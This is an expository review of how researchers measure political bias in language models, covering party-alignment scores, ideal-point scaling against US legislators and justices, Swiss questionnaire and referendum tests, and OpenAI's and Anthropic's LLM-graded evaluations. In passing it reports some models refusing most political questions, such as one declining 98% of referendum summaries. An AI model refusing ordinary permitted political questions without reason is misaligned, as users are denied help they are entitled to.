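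### How certain the model is of its vote

A model that answers "for" may have been close to answering "against". Chen and colleagues measured a model's certainty using the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They divided the larger of the probabilities of "for" and "against" by the sum of the two. If a model gives "for" a probability of 0.6 and "against" 0.3, its certainty is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Certainty ranges from 0.5, when both answers are equally likely, to 1.

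GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini almost always had a certainty close to 1. Llama 2 7B was much less certain, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions. Chen and colleagues take the high values as a sign of "strong and stable ideological commitments", but a model that answered "for" to every motion with a probability of 0.99 would be just as certain without having any ideology.

The formula also ignores every other possible reply. A model that gives "for" a probability of 0.02 and "against" 0.01, and would almost certainly refuse to vote, also scores 0.67. This matters little for most of the models, which nearly always replied in the required format, but 15% of Mistral 7B's replies to the Dutch motions were unusable.

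### Adding a party's name to the motion

A model might also vote differently on the same motion if the prompt names a particular party as its sponsor. To test this, Chen and colleagues put every motion to the models again, attributing it to each party in the parliament in turn. To calculate their Entity Bias Index, they take the number of motions a model supports when the prompt names a party, subtract the number it supports when the prompt names none, and divide the difference by the total number of motions.

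Suppose a model supports 120 of 200 motions when no party is named and 90 when the prompt attributes all 200 to one party. The index for that party is (90 − 120) / 200, or −15%.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the index. If naming the party turned 30 votes from "for" to "against" and 30 others from "against" to "for", the index would be zero, even though naming the party had changed 60 of the 200 votes. Reporting the two kinds of change separately would avoid this.

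When a model already supports most motions, the index can also fall further than it can rise. A model that starts with 120 supported motions can rise by at most 40 points but fall by 60, and one that starts with 180 can rise by at most 10 but fall by 90. Negative bias will therefore tend to look stronger than positive bias in such models.

Chen and colleagues did find stronger and more consistent negative bias, mainly against right-wing parties. The clearest negative values were for four Dutch parties (the centre-right VVD, the Calvinist SGP, the PVV and FvD), the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini had especially strong negative values for right-wing parties in all three countries. Limited room to rise can't explain this difference between parties, because every party's index starts from the same number of supported motions.

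Positive bias was usually smaller. In the Netherlands, it tended to favour left and centre-left parties such as the Socialist Party, GroenLinks-PvdA and the social-liberal D66. This was particularly so in Llama 2 7B, though that model also favoured BBB, a populist farmers' party. Some models shifted in the same direction for all or nearly all of a country's parties. Llama 2 7B and Falcon3 7B became more supportive when the prompt named any Spanish party, while Mistral 7B became less supportive for nearly all the Norwegian ones. NorskGPT, the Norwegian model, favoured the Socialist Left but showed negative bias towards both the Red Party and the Conservatives.

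The text of the motion stays the same, so the name causes the change, though it is less clear why. A human legislator might also read a vague motion on asylum differently if it came from the PVV, because the sponsor is a clue to the motion's purpose. The index can't separate this kind of inference from dislike of a party. The same problem arises when party names sway LLM evaluators.

### One scale for models, legislators and justices

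Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with individual politicians and judges in the United States. The models included much newer ones than Chen and colleagues had used, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. For Congress, they told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor since 2007. They then placed the models on a map with 1,327 real members of Congress. For the Supreme Court, each model pretended to be a judge and chose a side, or neither, in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They compared the models with the 16 justices who served in that period.

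The Supreme Court scale uses item response theory, a method that estimates people's positions from their answers to many questions. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes how this works for lawmakers. Each lawmaker has a position on a line. Each bill has a popularity, which is its general tendency to attract yes votes, and a polarity, which is how strongly and in which direction the vote depends on the lawmaker's position. The chance of a yes vote rises with the bill's popularity plus its polarity times the lawmaker's position.

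In a common version of the formula, a lawmaker at +1 has an 82% chance of voting yes on a bill with a polarity of 1.5 and a popularity of 0, and a lawmaker at −1 has an 18% chance. Either lawmaker's vote is therefore good evidence of their position. If the popularity is 3 instead, the chances rise to 99% and 82%, and a yes vote is very weak evidence. Researchers see only the votes, so they estimate the positions, popularities and polarities together.

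The votes alone don't determine which end of the line is conservative, because the line would fit them equally well with left and right swapped. Aldahoul and colleagues fixed the direction by putting Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side. For Congress, they used W-NOMINATE in two dimensions, a related method that places people who often vote alike close together.

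On the main dimension in Congress, which mostly separates Democrats from Republicans, the models were to the left of the typical Republican and were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 were among the most conservative, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was among the most liberal.

At least one of these positions, that of Llama 3.2 1B, means little. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, the model's votes on a set of bills from one recent Congress agreed with each other slightly less than they would by chance. The model seems to have responded more to the order of the options than to the bills.

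The second dimension usually represents civil rights and social justice. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models are liberal on it, but their description is inconsistent. They call the upper end of this axis conservative, yet place most models both "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the typical Democrat. The finding is hard to rely on until they resolve the inconsistency.

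On the Supreme Court scale, every model fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and the most liberal models fell to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the court's liberal justices. The four most liberal models were all small, the opposite of the pattern Exler and colleagues found with German party statements. The scale also places Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, so a model's position to the left of those two is weaker evidence of a liberal leaning than it seems. This order is surprising because Kennedy was the court's best-known swing vote and Gorsuch is usually considered more conservative than Roberts.

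The models may have affected the scale. Chen and colleagues kept models out of the fitting, but Aldahoul and colleagues estimated the positions of 40 models and 16 justices together, so most of the "voters" were models. In 305 of the 1,749 cases, no votes by individual justices were recorded, so only the models' answers could determine the popularity and polarity of those cases. The scale can then partly measure a habit that many models share, political or not. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, raised a similar concern about putting citizens and politicians on one scale, where the estimates can be sensitive to modelling assumptions and the choice of data.

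The models also sided with the court's Republican and Democratic camps at similar rates, partly because many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each model's vote as +1 if it matched the majority of the Republican side and −1 if it matched the majority of the Democratic side, then computed the variance. A variance of 1 means an even split, and 0 means that the model always sided with the same camp. The median model had a variance of 0.99 on court cases, equivalent to a split of about 55 to 45. A model that voted at random would have a similar variance and would probably land near the middle of the scale, which is also to the left of Roberts and Kennedy.

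For bills, the median variance was 0.66. Aldahoul and colleagues also describe this as essentially an even split, but it corresponds to about 79 to 21. The interpretation depends on how they coded bills that majorities of both parties supported, since a yes vote on those bills matches both parties.

The same team also had the models answer 46 policy questions from a large national survey in the role of a voter. Every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative models were close to the average weak Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the contrast to the wording, because the text of a bill or court case rarely makes clear which answer is the liberal one. If so, asking a model to vote on bills and cases partly tests whether it can identify the liberal and conservative sides, and a model that can't may look moderate however it would answer plain policy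 questions.

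## What party-alignment scores miss

A model that agrees with left-wing parties on an election questionnaire might still disagree with them on the text of an actual bill. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year and the parties publish a recommendation on most of them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler gave language models both a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and the texts of past referenda. The models were closest to left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most models were closest to centrist parties on the referenda.

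### One country, two instruments

Barmettler used 67 questions from Smartvote's questionnaire for the 2023 election to the National Council, the lower house of parliament, leaving out eight about dividing up a budget. The models were given each question in German with arguments for and against, and could reply only yes, rather yes, rather no or no. He compared 66 models with 184 elected members who had filled in the same questionnaire. The members belong to six parties, listed here from left to right: the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the liberal FDP and the right-wing populist SVP.

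The other instrument consists of 48 national referenda from March 2021 to March 2026, on subjects such as a ban on face coverings, a climate law and electronic identity cards. Nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, read text from the official voting booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh and answered yes or no. The text came in three lengths, from a summary paragraph to the whole booklet with both sides' arguments. The main results come from the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of those, so the results cover eight models. A model's score with a party is the share of votes on which its answer matched the party's recommendation.

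### How Smartvote answers become a percentage

Smartvote codes yes as 100, rather yes as 75, rather no as 25 and no as 0. Barmettler computes agreement from the squared differences between these codes:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's code − party's code)² / 100²)

The table shows what single answers are worth under this formula, and what they would be worth if he had used plain differences.

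| Model | Legislator | Squared differences | Plain differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| yes | rather yes | 94% | 75% |
| rather yes | rather no | 75% | 50% |
| yes | rather no | 44% | 25% |
| yes | no | 0% | 0% |
| no usable answer (coded 50) | yes or no | 75% | 50% |

Squaring the differences between answers reduces the penalty for moderate answers. A model and a legislator on opposite sides of a question still score 75% agreement if both answer cautiously. An unanswered question also scores at least 75% agreement with every legislator, because Barmettler counts it as 50, the midpoint. He limited this effect by excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. When he repeated the calculation with unsquared differences, all 66 models kept the same left-to-right pattern, so the formula mainly affects how high the scores are.

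The level of an agreement score depends on the formula, which matters when comparing studies. Smartvote used its square-root formula until 2025, according to its *Voting recommendation*. Answers that give a model 91% agreement under Barmettler's formula would give it 70% under the square-root formula.

*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a candidate on Smartvote can gain from a cautious style. The researchers used a computer search to find the answers that would put an invented candidate in as many voters' top recommendations as possible. In almost every canton, this candidate appeared in the top recommendations of more than half the voters, ahead of every real candidate. In Zurich, only two of its 75 answers were at the ends of the scale. A language model that habitually answers "rather yes" or "rather no" will likewise match many politicians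 fairly well, partly because it hedges.

### From the left to the centre

For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls at every step from the SP to the SVP, and +1 means it rises at every step. The mean across the eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda.

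The models can have a positive value without being right-wing. A model that agreed most with Die Mitte, followed by the FDP, the GLP, the SVP, the Greens and the SP, would have a correlation of +0.6. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte on the referenda, while Claude agreed most with the GLP on both instruments. Average agreement with the SP fell by 37 percentage points between the two instruments, while agreement with the FDP fell by only 6 points.

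The p-value for the change is 0.008, the lowest this test can produce with eight models, which happens only when all eight correlations move in the same direction.

Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referenda (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.55). This finding is much weaker. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The models' questionnaire positions also barely differ, since all 66 are less spread out on the main axis than the members of most single parties. The test could therefore miss a real relationship between the two instruments.

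Human politicians usually vote in line with their questionnaire answers. *What Makes MPs Change their Positions?* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009) examined 34 Smartvote questions that later came up in the Swiss parliament and found that members voted in line with their earlier answers about 85% of the time. Smartvote's analysis of its data from 2019 to 2023 also found that answers and votes mostly matched. But these studies compare answers and votes on the same issues, whereas Barmettler's two instruments cover different issues. Some of the apparent difference in the models' positions may therefore come from the choice of topics. Asking each model about the same proposal in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of topic.

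### Why the two instruments disagree

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, while the referenda concern specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that becomes more cautious when given a bill's costs would align more closely with the parties that defend existing law, even if it hadn't moved to the right.

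This is plausible, but principles and bills are hard to separate. One Smartvote question, whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is about as specific as many ballot proposals. The models also saw arguments for and against with every Smartvote question but none in the referendum summaries. Barmettler uses this difference to reject the idea that balanced information caused the shift. It also counts against his own explanation, because the drawbacks of a proposal were easier to see on the questionnaire.

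The change from four answers to two is another possible explanation, because merging answers can reverse the order of the parties. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to ten questions. One party answers "rather yes" to five and "rather no" to five, and another answers "yes" to seven and "no" to three. With squared-difference scoring, the first party scores 88% and the second 79%. When the answers are reduced to yes and no, the first scores 50% and the second 70%. Barmettler rules out this explanation in his discussion, arguing that merging answers cannot reverse the order, but he concedes in his limitations section that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scale from a real shift.

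In the Swiss data, though, this effect probably works in the opposite direction from the observed result. Barmettler notes that members of the centre parties give more moderate answers, which the four-point formula rewards. Switching to yes and no should have removed that advantage, but the centre parties still gained ground. Recomputing the Smartvote scores with only yes and no would settle the point without new data.

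The more serious worry is that the models may remember the results. Their training data probably include news reports on many of these referenda, and GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48. Barmettler compared each model's record on votes held before and after its release and found no significant drop. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, matched 75% of the earlier outcomes and 62.5% of the later ones. However, only eight votes took place after its release, so a single vote changes the later figure by 12.5 percentage points, and the newest models had hardly any later votes.

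Barmettler argues that even if the models remembered referendum outcomes, this could not have moved them to the centre, because knowing which side won doesn't determine which party a vote matches. That holds only if every party is on the winning side equally often. If Die Mitte wins more referenda than the SP, as one would expect of a centre party, a model that recites the results will agree more with Die Mitte. GPT-5.4 differed from the electorate on only one vote, so its party scores must be within about two points of the electorate's own. It was also the most consistent model across the four languages, which is what Barmettler says one would expect from memorisation.

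Memory can't be the full explanation, since Grok matched the outcome only 60% of the time and its correlation also changed. Still, the study would be easier to interpret if it included the scores of a hypothetical voter who always sides with the majority.

### Models that mostly say no, or yes

Grok and Mistral Large voted against change, whichever side proposed it. Grok voted yes on three proposals and Mistral Large on eight, out of 48. Barmettler could classify 23 of the 48 as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral Large rejected 78% and 88%.

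A party-alignment score makes a model's habit of saying yes or no regardless of content look like a political position. If such a model says yes to a share m of the proposals and a party recommends yes on a share p, their expected agreement is m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p). Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on 60% of proposals and a conservative one on 40%. A model that always says no then scores 40% with the left-wing party and 60% with the conservative one. A model that always says yes gets the reverse scores and appears to support the parties that propose change.

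The other six models answered yes to between 45% and 65% of the German summaries, so a habit of voting no does not explain their shift. They may have become more cautious than they were on the questionnaire, but testing this would require knowing how often they answered yes there.

Researchers can't assume that the habit goes in one direction. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used the same Smartvote edition but reduced the answers to yes and no. They showed each model a politician's answers to 60 questions and had it predict that politician's answer to another. The base version of OLMo, a small open model, predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases.

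*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal classification tasks. In English, the models tended to answer "no" even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. The study found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. On personality questionnaires, however, models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, according to research reviewed in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

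### A better questionnaire and a smaller lean

Reversing the statements is a standard defence, and *Only a Little to the Left* uses it in its score. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues took statements from the Political Compass test and from the World Values Survey, whose questions social scientists have developed and documented over decades. They labelled each statement as left or right and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a politically opposite version. Their stance-detection software sorted the models' answers into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated.

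The bias on each side's statements is the share of relevant answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The total bias is the bias on right-wing statements minus the bias on left-wing ones, divided by two. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so habitual agreement cancels out as long as both sides are represented among the statements. A model that accepts every left-wing statement and rejects every right-wing one scores (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1.

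With this measure, Faulborn and colleagues compared the two questionnaires on 11 models. The Political Compass made GPT-3.5 look much further left than the World Values Survey did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of several smaller models. GPT-4 was close to the centre on both. The models' rankings also differed somewhat between the questionnaires, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economic and 0.60 on cultural questions. No model was clearly on the right on either questionnaire, so the choice of questionnaire affected the size of the lean more than its direction.

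All 11 models are now several generations old, and the figures for GPT-3.5 are weak evidence about current chatbots. The design also has a weakness. One original statement praises a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament or elections, and GPT-4's "opposite" calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Conservatives in most democracies would accept that too. If agreeing with it counts as left-wing, a model moves left by endorsing parliamentary government. Two of the researchers decided which statements were left or right, so the results depend on their judgement, whereas a party-alignment score depends on real parties.

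### Answers that are missing, and answers that change with the language

The finding that all models cluster on the centre-left covers only those that answered enough Smartvote questions to be scored. The excluded models were not a random sample. They included two Gemini models, and the newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 84% of the questions.

Refusals also depend on the amount of text and on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referenda when given a short German summary but only 13% when given the full text. Grok refused longer texts more often, rejecting 22% to 27% of those in German and at least half of those in French, but under 9% otherwise. Refusals can also depend on whether prompts are sent through the programming interface, which most studies use but most users don't. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes tests before the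 2024 European election in which ChatGPT answered every prompt sent through that interface but refused 10% of those typed in by hand.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Timoneda points out that if researchers code refusals as neutral, three different systems can all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10: one that refuses every question, one that always gives the same balanced answer, and one that tells liberal and conservative users what each group wants to hear. Reporting the refusal rate next to the score would at least identify the first.

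For some models, differences between languages are larger than differences between parties. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 98% of the referenda and Claude on 94%, compared with 58% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is uncertain because Mistral refused 42% of those questions, leaving only about 28 answers. Llama's swing, from 65% yes in German to 94% in Italian, is better supported.

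Under the formula for habitual answers, a model that answered regardless of content and said yes as often as Mistral did in German would agree 43% with the left-wing party in the earlier example and 57% with the conservative one. With Mistral's Romansh rate, it would agree 56% with the left-wing party and 44% with the conservative one, so changing only the language of the questions would change which party it was closest to.

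French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, so the models may simply reflect the opinions of each language's speakers. Barmettler tested this and found no significant correlation between the voting gaps and the gaps in the models' answers. With only 48 votes, however, the test could easily have missed a modest correlation.

### The centre of one country

On Barmettler's map of the Swiss parliament, the 66 models sit to the left of the average legislator but nearest to the GLP and Die Mitte. Both descriptions are accurate because the SVP, by far the largest party with 58 of the 184 members in the sample, pulls the average to the right. A newspaper could report such a result as "left of centre" or as "close to the centre parties". An earlier paper, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), tested ChatGPT on a 30-question version of Smartvote. Seven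 of the 12 candidates closest to it belonged to the GLP or its youth wing.

Neither description carries over to another country. The models that Chen and colleagues tested held different positions relative to the parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Results are also hard to compare over time within one country. The seat-based score for Germany can change when the parliament does. Smartvote rewrites its questionnaire for every election and warns users in its *Frequently asked questions* not to compare political profiles from different elections directly. The same warning applies to a model tested in 2023 and its successor tested on the next election's questionnaire.

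### A reference that anyone can check

Despite these faults, party-alignment scores can be checked in detail, which is hard to achieve any other way. The parties' answers are public, and no grader's opinion enters the comparison. A company that disputes its model's 40% agreement with a conservative party can see which statements the two answer differently and recalculate the percentage with another formula. It couldn't break down an LLM evaluator's score of −2 in this way. Barmettler published his data and code, so readers can test most of the objections above, including the effect of the four-point scale.

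Party-alignment scores still depend on human judgement about which questions to ask. In a simulation by Berdoz and colleagues, picking the most favourable subset of Smartvote's questions raised a party's share of recommendations by up to 261%. But the questions and answers are both public, so a critic can find a slanted selection and show what a different one would have produced.

A one-word answer doesn't show how a model explains an issue, and openness doesn't fix that. Two models that both answer "no" to a higher minimum wage get the same score for that answer, even if only one of them would explain the case for it fairly. A citizen who asks a chatbot about a referendum usually wants an explanation, and its framing, omissions and tone appear only in free text.

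## How LLM evaluators score single answers and paired answers

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method that uses a language model to grade such explanations. OpenAI's evaluator reads one answer at a time and scores it against a written standard (absolute scoring). Anthropic's evaluator reads the answers to two opposing requests and decides whether one is better than the other (relative scoring).

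Free text is worth grading because it is closer to what users read. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow slice of everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from requests that people with different leanings might plausibly make. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a commenter adds that forced-choice questions bring out a model's latent tendencies, while users mostly experience how well the model compensates for them. Quizzes are still useful because a user who insists on a yes or no may get an answer without that compensation.

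### One answer against a written standard

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Some topics, such as immigration and energy independence, come from the US parties' platforms, and others, such as gender roles and parenting, come from cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. The neutral immigration question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI includes the charged questions as a stress test, because typical users write more mildly.

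The evaluator looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Axis | What counts as bias | Example on the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreement about facts | Putting the user's words "job killer" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the political stance in the prompt | "Yes, these greedy employers are robbing their workers!" |
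| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the increase is long overdue." |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side | Two paragraphs on low earners and one sentence on employers |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss wage policy." |

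The grader is GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. It lists the problems it finds on each axis, scores each axis, and then gives the whole answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI's published, simplified instructions contain no formula for combining the axis scores, so they leave the grader to determine whether a personal opinion counts more than a missing argument.

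The standard comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. For instance, a refusal counts as biased only if the Model Spec doesn't justify it. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate this standard, and used them to refine the grader's instructions and check its scores. The method therefore relies on an OpenAI model to interpret OpenAI's own policy.

### What a score of 0.1 means

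Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The biased answers mostly contained opinions in the model's own voice, one-sided coverage or escalation. Refusals and invalidation of the user were rare.

The reference answers don't score zero either. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, but it also means that a balanced text scores above 0. If the reference answers averaged 0.05, for example, GPT-4o's 0.107 would be 0.057 above the ideal, and a model with a 30% lower score, about 0.075, would be only 0.025 above it. Its excess bias would be less than half of GPT-4o's. If the reference answers averaged 0.08 instead, the lower-scoring model would score as more objective than the answers that define objectivity. Readers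 therefore need the reference answers' score to know how much bias is left in a model.

The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that favours Democrats and one that favours Republicans could both get 0.1. OpenAI's closest evidence of direction is that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along with liberal users more readily, or the liberal questions may be more provocative, in which case an impartial model could produce the same result. On immigration, for example, the liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one asks why the country doesn't use its military to make the borders safer. OpenAI could test this by writing pairs of charged questions that make the same accusation against each side.

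OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. Most of the responses presumably have nothing to do with politics, and if one in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on what score counts as a sign of bias. Even the reference answers score above zero, so the cut-off must be above zero too, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

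Some other single-answer scales do show which side an answer favours. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), the evaluator places an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means it presents only one side of the issue and 5 means it presents only the other. A 2 means that about 75% of the answer favours the first side, and refusals get a separate label. The scale describes only the text, so the evaluator is told to ignore whether the user asked for a one-sided answer. A speech for a higher minimum wage, written at the user's request, would therefore get a 1 or a 5. OpenAI's rubric, which assesses whether the model did something wrong, wouldn't count the speech's one-sidedness as bias.

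In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), several evaluators give each answer a stance score with a direction and also mark it for four kinds of bias, using a scheme inspired by OpenAI's. They mark whether the answer treats one position as the only defensible one, uses loaded framing, omits one side's facts or arguments, or makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. The majority of the evaluators decides each mark.

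### Two answers to opposite requests

Anthropic calls its relative method Paired Prompts. A pair might be "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise" and the same request with "should not rise". Anthropic had used a manual version since February 2025, then automated it to cover 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing essays and funny stories, finding supporting research, evaluating evidence and saying whether the model would support a policy.

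The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produces three measures. The main one, even-handedness, is whether both requests get equally helpful answers. The other two are how often the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public repository for the method, the grader reads both answers and chooses one of three options: (A) the first answer is better, (B) the second is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments and opinions on evidence and persuasiveness; stories and jokes on originality, execution and how engaging they are; and explanations and analysis on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.

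Anthropic doesn't simply count the grader's choices. It takes the probability that the grader assigns to the token "C" and counts the pair as even-handed if this probability passes 0.5. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Four invented pairs show what this does:

| Pair | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | even-handed |
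| 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.52 | even-handed |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.45 | not even-handed |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | not even-handed |

This model would score 50%. Pair 2 passes although the grader nearly favored the first answer. Pair 3 fails although "similarly helpful" was the most likely choice and the grader didn't clearly favor either side. A single cut-off makes the score easy to explain, but if a model has many borderline pairs, a small change in the grader's probabilities could move its score by several points.

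The percentage also doesn't show which side got the better answer. With a score of 94%, 81 of the 1,350 pairs did not count toward the percentage. If the progressive answer was better in all 81, that would be strong evidence of a left-wing lean, but an even split would be evidence only of inconsistency. The grader's probabilities for A and B contain this information, so anyone who runs the test could report it. The evaluator in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares the treatment of a left-coded and a right-coded topic, rates the asymmetry from 0 to 2, and reports its direction as left, right or none.

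For refusals and opposing perspectives, the grader rates each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic adds the probabilities that the grader gives to ratings 4 and 5. If these are 0.35 and 0.25, the answer's value is 0.6. Anthropic then averages the values of the two answers and again uses a cut-off of 0.5. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusals as long as the model does what the user asked.

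The scale for opposing perspectives is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, a 1 is a clear, confident argument, and a 5 is an answer so hedged that the reader can hardly identify a position. Anthropic nevertheless treats a higher percentage as better. That makes sense for a question about the evidence on minimum wages, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay would probably not want a 5. Averaging over a pair also hides unequal hedging, since a model that hedges every conservative essay and no progressive one can have the same average as a model that hedges half of each.

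### Six models and their settings

The November 2025 results include the 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that newspapers reported. As the table shows, the models did not all run under the same conditions. A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, and thinking means the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
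| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | no | lowest setting |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | yes | on |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes | off |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | no | low |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | yes | – |

Anthropic describes the top four models as similar. If the pairs were independent, a score of 94% would have a margin of about 1.3 points either way from sampling error alone, so the one-point differences between neighbouring models mean little. The three-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini is larger than sampling error would explain, but Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals.

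The settings are a bigger problem for the comparison with GPT-5, because Claude's system prompt included instructions to treat political viewpoints even-handedly and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic included system prompts where they were publicly available and acknowledges that they can appreciably change the results. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may be partly due to these instructions. Llama 4's score of 66% is too low to be explained this way, especially since Llama had its own system prompt.

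Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of responses, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). Anthropic first published 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure eleven days later, which moved the model from below Grok and Llama to just above them. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9% of requests, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 almost never refused.

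The grader belongs to the same family as two of the tested models, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders, including GPT-5, and got broadly similar results. Anthropic also notes that scores depend on how strict the grading criteria are. Almost no pair would pass if both answers had to contain a word like "although" in the same position, but if they only had to be about the same length, a pair would pass even if one essay was much more persuasive. Anthropic chose criteria between these extremes, and the 94% pass rate depends on that choice.

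An outside team's results show that these percentages mean little outside their original set-up. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs with a different Claude model, Haiku 4.5, as the grader. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model from Meta, scored 82.0% when instructed to be unbiased, 16 points more than Anthropic reported for the much larger Llama 4. The grader, the instructions and the model all differ, so the gap doesn't show that the older model is fairer.

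The same experiment offers some evidence that the measure responds to real slant. Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from four editorial viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and its even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. Because the training texts came from both sides, the fall reflects more uneven treatment, not necessarily a shift left or right. The model scored 64.8% in another version, where each training prompt stated the text's viewpoint and the test prompts used the label "UNBIASED" instead. Harris and colleagues caution that a Claude model also wrote the training texts, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. They also reported the difference in hedging within a pair, which avoids the problem with Anthropic's average.

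### Higher scores and a changing test

Anthropic still uses the 1,350 pairs in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores Mythos 5.1 at 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one.

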